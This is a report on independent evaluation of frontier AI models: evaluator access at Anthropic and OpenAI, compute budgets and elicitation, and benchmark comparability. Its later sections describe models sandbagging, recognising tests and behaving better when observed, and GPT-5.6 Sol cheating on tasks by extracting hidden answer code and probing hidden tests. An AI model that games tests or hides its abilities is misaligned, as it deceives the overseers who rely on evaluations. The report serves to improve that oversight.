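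The recommendation for disclosure is a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish its plans for acting on the report's recommendations. Announcing only that a review took place could do harm, because people might take the developer's participation as proof that its practices were sound.

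Escalation is the least developed part of the proposal. Findings would go to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body. If these fail, the paper suggests going to government, but accepts that this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. It does not work out how serious a concern must be to move up a level, so the evaluator and developer could end up disputing whether to escalate a danger that the evaluator considers urgent.

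### What Anthropic agreed to

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access".

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, was awkward. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic announced the partnership on 18 September. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic had been running a joint business group since the previous December. Anthropic is also paying for Accenture's work.

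The arrangement Anthropic announced with METR on 15 October comes much closer to the recommendations. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in limited categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

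UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly dispute a redaction, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. So far METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has also created a middle tier for evaluators who get less information but can still publish freely. Those in a lower tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

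Even limited redactions can remove important evidence. In November, METR published a report, based on deep access, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But it said that redactions had removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers therefore lacked some of the evidence they would need to check an alarming conclusion. METR had started the investigation months earlier, perhaps on other terms, so this may not be a fair test of the October agreement.

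### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quote much of the announcement, and Mother Jones describes some of the limits.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
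| Goodfire, a lab that studies models' internals | Training runs, to find and correct undesired behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second assessment, agreed only provisionally, would test OpenAI's monitors | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
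| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment evaluations OpenAI uses in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes behaviour | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Within the chosen run, METR sets its own priorities and decides which experiments to try. Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience for the findings, although Goodfire will publish some of them.

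Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Evidence could disprove these claims, which makes the assessment more informative than a general review.

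According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property, but not simply because the information is unfavourable. The same principle applies to Apollo's two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

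Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has selected, though it can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees whose concerns management does not share may well keep quiet. The rule came a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, though OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

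Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that reviewers routinely ignore a certain kind of alarm. Apollo might be able to establish this from the review logs. If it can't, and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but the public would not learn what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and mistakes, but people often mention things in conversation that nobody recorded, and these are hard to establish independently.

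### Employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators by pointing out what they have missed. Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team as well as the staff they meet. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms it describes are consistent with Apollo's own account. Mowshowitz was pleased with the choice of assessors and thought the investigations valuable, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, a weaker promise, and did not mention Altman's commitment.

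OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

The reply is partly fair, since nobody had agreed a standard and a first phase is unlikely to get everything right. But OpenAI did not need an industry standard to know what "employee-like" meant, and it had models to follow. Anthropic's terms with METR were a month old. In October, METR had also published a proposal for alignment assessments meant to establish the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. METR said that outside researchers should ideally be able to use the company's code and infrastructure, including the training code, about as freely as an employee working on similar questions. OpenAI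 acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than this proposal. It had evidently read the proposal and chosen a smaller assessment, and its best defence would be to explain why.

### The objections and the comparison with inspectors

Developers most readily object that evaluators will learn trade secrets and take them to a rival. People who work on site overhear conversations and see things outside their remit. Banks and nuclear facilities face the same problem and admit inspectors anyway. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms and have read-only access to the relevant systems. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can go only to agreed "strategic points" in a facility, and the state must consent to each inspector and can send someone to accompany them.

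OpenAI therefore has a respectable precedent for vetting the assessors' staff and escorting visitors, as it did in the summer pilot, when evaluators used company devices that never left the building. Secrecy is a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which employees may talk to the evaluators, because the evaluators are already inside and bound by confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, modelled on the one-year restriction that stops certain senior US bank examiners from working for banks they supervised. With such a rule, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

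The legal worry is harder to dismiss because an evaluator's report can become evidence. A US court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's analysis of a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, a developer that invites scrutiny creates records that a more secretive competitor does not have. But an assessment that could never produce an embarrassing document would be worth little. The developer and evaluator can agree that the evaluator will warn the developer of any legal demand and seek confidential treatment, though Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to live with the risk.

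Hosting evaluators takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff, but cost seems a weak objection for developers to raise, since OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had itself "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The shortage of evaluators is more serious. METR now has people assigned to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and every researcher it embeds is unavailable for other tests. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote in comments published by Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of examined practice behind them. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

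Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the comparison with bank examiners is imperfect. The largest difference is probably that a bank can't send its examiners away because it dislikes their questions, whereas METR and Apollo are at these companies by agreement and would need another agreement to return.

That dependence makes the last objection, that evaluators will grow too close to their hosts, more worrying than it would be at a bank. People who share an office for a year make friends and start to see problems from the company's side. Regulators deal with this partly by rotating inspectors, but few people have the skills to replace an embedded AI evaluator, and each newcomer would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' coworkers who are not embedded could review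 the team's findings instead. Anthropic's terms complicate this because, to protect the company's secrets, the METR team works separately even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those researchers can't see the team's work. A reviewer from outside the team would need enough access to challenge its findings.

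## What a low or clean result shows: compute, time, elicitation and evaluation awareness

An evaluator can have excellent access to a model and still wrongly report that it can't do something. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of time, lacked a tool, needed a few more tries or failed on purpose. A failure is evidence of inability only if the evaluator did enough elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Clean results on tests of behaviour are also weaker evidence if the model recognised the test.

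### Repeated attempts

Language models respond differently each time they attempt a task, so they may fail several times and then succeed. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds in 3% of attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 (1 − 0.97^100).

By the same reasoning, a few failures rule out little. After n failures and no successes, an evaluator can exclude, with 95% confidence, only success rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 45% after five attempts, 26% after ten and 3% after 100. In results that UK AISI published for its hacking puzzles, models from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview had an average of five runs per puzzle. A model that failed a puzzle five times might still solve it in nearly half of attempts. The average score across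 all the puzzles is much more precise because it draws on far more runs, so five runs per puzzle may be enough to compare models, but not to conclude that a model cannot solve a particular puzzle.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts do not share a cause of failure. Suppose a model solves 3 tasks out of 100 every time and never solves the other 97. Its average success rate is 3%, and the formula would use that average to predict about 95 tasks solved after 100 attempts at each. The model would still have solved only three. Attempts can also share a cause of failure, such as a broken tool, a refusal or a fact the model doesn't know. Retrying does not fix these, so evaluators need to read the failed attempts as well as count them.

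Extra attempts are also less useful to an attacker who can't tell which one worked. A hacker usually knows when they have broken into a system, but someone with 100 versions of a laboratory protocol may not know which is right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from UK AISI, measured how much this kind of feedback helps on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Letting models answer repeatedly raised their scores by 25 percentage points when they were told after each try whether they were right, and by 9 points when they were not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to someone who can't recognise the right answer, because a question counted as solved if any of the model's answers was correct.

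Whether an attacker can afford many attempts depends on the price. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, proposes reporting the expected cost per success, or the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one of the company's challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success.

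Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved if the cost of a success is manageable. This makes sense for criminals who attack many weakly defended systems and lose little when they fail. But a spy who targets one closely watched network may get only one attempt, since a failure could alert the defenders, so the 1.7% success rate matters more in that case than the $224 cost.

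### Larger token budgets

Evaluators also have to decide how long each attempt may last. They often set a token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write. With a larger budget, the model can explore more options and recover from its mistakes.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by UK AISI and Irregular in March 2026, reports that recent models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones on hacking tasks. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved by at least one model by 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. UK AISI had tracked progress with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which is more than four doublings short of 50 million.

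UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* later reported that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. The 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation, because UK AISI has put the longest task in its cyber suite at 12 hours. With the larger budget, horizons also grew about 60% faster across successive models released over the past year. An evaluator who uses small budgets may therefore underestimate both what models can do and how quickly they are improving.

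Small token budgets distort results most on long tasks, because a fixed cap cuts these off first. Long tasks are often the ones that matter most for systemic risk. UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a human would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. No model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

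The gains outside hacking vary widely. McFadyen and colleagues tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five other benchmarks, with much larger budgets than evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
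| TerminalBench | Tasks in a computer terminal | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the test used only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators already give models large budgets for them. HealthBench scores also barely changed, but there the budget grew more than 600-fold. UK AISI thinks compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Many questions about biological weapons may resemble HealthBench more than the hacking tasks, so evaluators can't assume that the cyber results apply to biological weapons.

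Scores also depend on how the budget is divided. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget into ten short attempts instead of one long one, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one. An evaluator who tries only one approach may miss capabilities that would show up with the other.

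Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its memory. For the largest budgets, UK AISI added a function that summarised earlier work so that the agent could continue after filling its working memory. UK AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. An attacker who builds better tools for a particular job could get better results from the same model.

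### What the Code requires

Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice covers the effort that developers must put into evaluations. Elicitation has to be at least state of the art. It must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the risk scenario, as well as the tools the model is likely to have in real use. Developers have to give their own evaluation teams and outside evaluators adequate resources:

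- Compute: enough for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and re-runs.
- Staff: enough people, with both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method of one's own, or three years of work in the field.
- Engineering: a budget and support, including for catching bugs and refusals.
- Time: enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, with the 20 business days mentioned earlier as an example.

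The Code gives no figure for compute, staffing or engineering budget. Any fixed number of tokens would soon be out of date, but the Code's term "adequate" leaves developers a lot of room to defend a small budget. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by testing whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. This is a better criterion because it adjusts as models improve. Performance can still level off because the scaffold is poor, so evaluators would need to vary the scaffold too.

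Matching an attacker's effort can be hard. In its security rules, the Code describes a non-state threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The Code applies this definition only to attacks on the developer, such as stealing the model, and not to misuse. But if a group with those resources misused a model, an evaluator with a week of access would struggle to match its effort.

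### What thorough testing costs

Individual runs are often cheap. In the March 2026 study, UK AISI spent an average of about $10, and at most $60, per run with a limit of 50 million tokens. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 steps cost less than $1 for easy challenges and close to $100 for a few of the hardest.

The total cost grows with the number of tasks and repeats. UK AISI's hacking suite had 71 tasks in the version that McFadyen and colleagues used. At $10 a run, five attempts at each task would cost about $3,600 and 100 attempts about $71,000. A government institute or a large developer could afford the larger sum, but a nonprofit that tests several models a year might struggle to. Human studies and expert review of the transcripts would cost extra. In the six-day investigation at OpenAI, the AI agents that helped analyse the records cost far more than that.

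Attempts that use many tokens also take a long time. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that the usual 3.3-hour limit on TerminalBench corresponds to about 7.3 million tokens. At that pace, an attempt with 50 million tokens would take almost a day. Evaluators can run many attempts at once only if they have enough computing capacity.

### Who supplies the compute

When an evaluator tests a closed model through an interface, the model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. The evaluator can pay for the requests, or the developer can provide free credits, but either way the developer decides how much capacity is available. Evaluators can use public computers to run simulated networks, analyse results and test open-weight models, but they can't run a closed model on them unless the developer lets the weights leave its systems.

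This dependence can narrow a test even when no one forbids any part of it. Suppose an evaluator wants to give a model five attempts at each of 71 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt used its full budget, the test would use 17.75 billion tokens and, with a quota of one million tokens a minute, would take more than 12 days of continuous running. An evaluator with four days, the time SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra, could complete fewer than two full attempts per task.

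If the developer sets a low usage quota, the evaluator has to make fewer attempts, shorten them or drop the longest tasks. All of these make it harder to detect a dangerous ability, and dropping the longest tasks removes the part of the test where a new model is most likely to surpass an old one. The developer may set a low quota without intending to influence the result, for example because its servers are busy in the weeks before a launch, when outside testing usually happens. Readers can judge how much the quota mattered if the report gives it along with the score.

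Government evaluators face the same dependence when they test closed models remotely, although they may be better placed to negotiate. UK AISI has run tests with budgets of 100 million tokens or more, so some developers evidently allow long runs. It has also hired technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The experts who led the drafting of the Code attribute this to active headhunting, fast recruitment and pay that was unusually high for government jobs.

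In the same July 2025 statement, published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and its whole AI Act team to 200. They praised the existing staff but said there were too few of them and that urgent deadlines took up their time. More computers would not solve this, because people still have to design the tests, fix the tools and read the transcripts.

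### Failing on purpose

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, can fail however many tokens it gets, and repeated attempts won't help if it has the same reason to fail each time. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and developers have to use techniques that minimise the risk of this.

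Researchers can induce sandbagging with the right prompts. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 samples of deliberate underperformance. In 99.3% of them, the model's written reasoning discussed the evaluation, and replacing that reasoning with a clean version restored correct performance. This is a good argument for giving evaluators the reasoning text. But the researchers induced the underperformance, so the result does not show that a model hiding an ability for its own reasons would write about it as openly.

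Developers' own checks have a similar gap. Anthropic had another model grade Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts for signs of deliberate inaccuracy, and its researchers reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic cautioned that such a check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model did not mention.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort results in either direction. A model may behave unusually well if it expects to be judged, or do something harmful if it recognises that it is in a simulation where nobody can get hurt. The rate of simulated supply-chain attacks that UK AISI measured for GPT-6 Astra could therefore be too high or too low.

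In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. It also cites a 2026 Apollo study in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about the test itself after training aimed purely at capabilities. If that result holds, developers may produce evaluation awareness without intending to.

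Li and colleagues tested whether 12 newer models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 746 transcripts, 413 of them from evaluations. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for the weakest model to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, the newest model in each family scored highest.

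These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on their conclusion. The models also mistook many real conversations for tests. In one part of the study, which used real agent sessions, the models answered that a session was a test 41% to 60% of the time on average, depending on which company's model had produced the session. A model that suspects a test everywhere, and behaves well as a result, would pose less of a problem for evaluators than one that can tell tests from real use.

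Most system cards rely on a simpler measure, how often the model mentions being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, show why this can be unreliable. They built probes that read the activations of six open-weight models, and the best probe for each model distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

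The probes may have detected differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chats, so they don't prove that the models recognised the tests without saying so. Still, if a model doesn't mention being tested, an evaluator can't conclude that it didn't recognise the test.

When a model frequently says that it is being tested, the test can become impossible to interpret. Heidari and colleagues describe a case, disclosed by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The evaluator considered its results unreliable because the model had so often said that it was being tested.

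### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence on whether evaluation awareness changes models' behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises an earlier study that compared how readily 25 models complied with requests when they seemed to be under observation and when they did not. The difference exceeded 1% in only five models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that another team inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

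*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a more worrying result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activations to suppress the kind of test awareness it expressed in words. The model then became more likely to take misaligned actions in some scenarios designed to tempt it, so at least some of its good behaviour in the unaltered test may have depended on recognising the test.

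These findings can all be true, because the models and the tests differ. Many models seem to act much the same whether or not they detect a test, so an evaluator should not assume that awareness invalidates every result. But reassuring results from open models are weak evidence about a closed frontier model that is better at detecting tests, so evaluators need to check whether awareness changes how the specific model they are evaluating behaves.

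### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to make the test look more like real use. OpenAI researchers proposed taking real conversations, removing the model's last reply and having the model under test write a new one. This avoids many of the artificial details that can reveal a test. But Li and colleagues found that even replacing the last nine messages did not remove the traces of the model that wrote the original conversation. The method is also harder to apply to dangerous actions, because few real conversations contain a suitable opportunity and nobody wants the model to act on a real target.

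A more direct approach is steering, in which researchers find a direction in the model's activations that separates tests from real use, then push the activations towards real use while the model runs. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), this made a small Llama model worse at telling tests from real use and reduced its accuracy on other tasks only modestly. Pushing in random directions did not have the same effects, so steering probably did not just confuse the model.

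Researchers have also tried steering on a model they had trained to write Python code in a particular style only during tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering reduced this test-only behaviour. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew which behaviour to look for. With an ordinary model, an evaluator who sees no change after steering can't easily tell whether the model was already behaving naturally or the steering failed.

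Strong steering can also damage the model. At some settings, one of the models that Heidari and colleagues studied returned empty responses. Steering requires access to activations, so most outside evaluators of closed models can't use it. They could ask the developer to run the steered tests, but they would need a way to verify the results.

Fine-tuning can expose sandbagging if the model's score jumps after training on correct solutions. It is less useful for testing behaviour, because training a model to act differently changes the behaviour the evaluator wanted to observe. Reading the model's reasoning text helps with both, but gives only a minimum estimate of evaluation awareness. Evaluators will probably need to combine several of these methods for some time.

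### What a report has to state

Before a report says that a model cannot do something, readers need the following:

- the version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the tools and scaffold it had
- the number of attempts and successes on each task, as well as the average
- the limits on tokens, time and money, and whether scores were still rising when the model reached them
- any feedback or human help the model received
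- the checks for software bugs, refusals and deliberate failure

The amount spent on testing matters most for tasks the model did not solve. Irregular contrasts a complex task that remains unsolved after $10,000 worth of tokens with one that the evaluator abandoned after $2. A results table would show 0% for both. Reports should give token counts alongside prices, because an attack that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year.

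An evaluator who reports the test conditions can replace "the model cannot" with a claim that others can check. For example, a report might say that a model failed all 300 attempts at a task, with up to 50 million tokens each, and that it made no further progress as the budget grew. If the attempts were independent, the success rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. An attacker with a better scaffold might still do better, so a developer deciding whether to release the model should leave a safety margin.

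A claim that a model does not do something needs further support. Li and colleagues recommend publishing an evaluation-awareness score next to each safety result. The report should also state how the evaluator measured awareness, whether the full reasoning text was available, how the test differed from real use, and whether the model's behaviour changed when the evaluator made the test more realistic or suppressed the model's awareness. If the model recognised the test in most runs and nobody checked whether this affected its behaviour, the evaluator can report only how the model acts when it believes it is being tested.

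## Shared benchmarks and when their scores can be compared

Two evaluators can each describe their test conditions in full and still publish scores that nobody should compare. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and people use it mainly to compare models with each other, with earlier models or with a danger threshold. Two scores on the same benchmark mean the same thing only if six conditions match:

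- Task set: the same tasks, in the same edition.
- Scoring rule: what counts as success, whether partial progress earns credit, and how to treat cheating.
- Harness: the scaffold that connects the model to the tasks.
- Attempts: the number of runs, and whether the score is the average or the best of them.
- Budget: the limits on tokens, time and money.
- Model version: the snapshot, its reasoning setting and its active safeguards.

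The scoring rule alone can change a model's score substantially. The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It therefore scores 30% if only full completions count and 69% if the score is the average share of steps completed. Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and never finished, scores 0% or 50%. Full completion is better evidence of whether an attacker could take over the network, but average steps are better for tracking models that can't yet finish.

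Models given equal token budgets can also differ widely in cost. The Decoder reports that a run of 100 million tokens on UK AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, DeepSeek V4-Pro could have used about 7 billion tokens. An attacker is more likely to run out of money than to hit a token limit, so comparing models at equal cost might be more relevant to misuse.

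### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. It doesn't measure a systemic risk, but it clearly shows how the harness affects scores, because the nonprofit ARC Prize tested one model with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% and 99.9%.

With the Standard harness, the model scored 62.7% and carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. Its best run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness. Memory evidently mattered more than extra reasoning, because the model still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than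 at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels on OpenAI's harness.

Many reports of the GPT-6 Astra launch compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, while the 99.9% came from a different one. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

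Both harnesses are legitimate, but for different purposes. A neutral harness is better for comparing companies, because a ranking based on each company's own software would partly reflect differences in the software. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs the higher score, since customers and attackers can use whatever features the developer sells. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

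### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating creates a different problem, because evaluators can agree on everything that happened in a run and still disagree about the score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which, like UK AISI's 80% horizon, measures task length by how long humans take. METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time, then finds where the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, the curve stays above 50% across the tested range, so the estimate becomes an extrapolation.

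In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption behind it |
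|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Exploiting a loophole shows the same ability as doing the task |

None of the three assumptions is very plausible, and METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. Discarding runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The choice of assumption also determines how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. If cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6.

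METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was sensible, but an independent judgement about a danger threshold then depended partly on the developer's own results. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would be a better remedy. METR also suspects that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so evaluators would need to use the same prompts and wording as well as the same scoring rule.

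Even without cheating, time horizons are better for following a trend than for describing one model. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

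The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

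### What ten runs can show

After its first test of Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer version of the model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by UK AISI, reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. This does not necessarily mean that the model had become twice as good.

A confidence interval shows how much of the gap could be luck. For a small number of runs, a good choice is the Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, the 95% interval is

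(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the midpoint is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap heavily, but overlap alone doesn't show whether the versions differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. By Fisher's exact test, if both versions had the same chance of success and nine successes between them in 20 runs, a gap of three or more would occur about 37% of the time. The runs on The Last Ones alone do not establish that the newer version is better.

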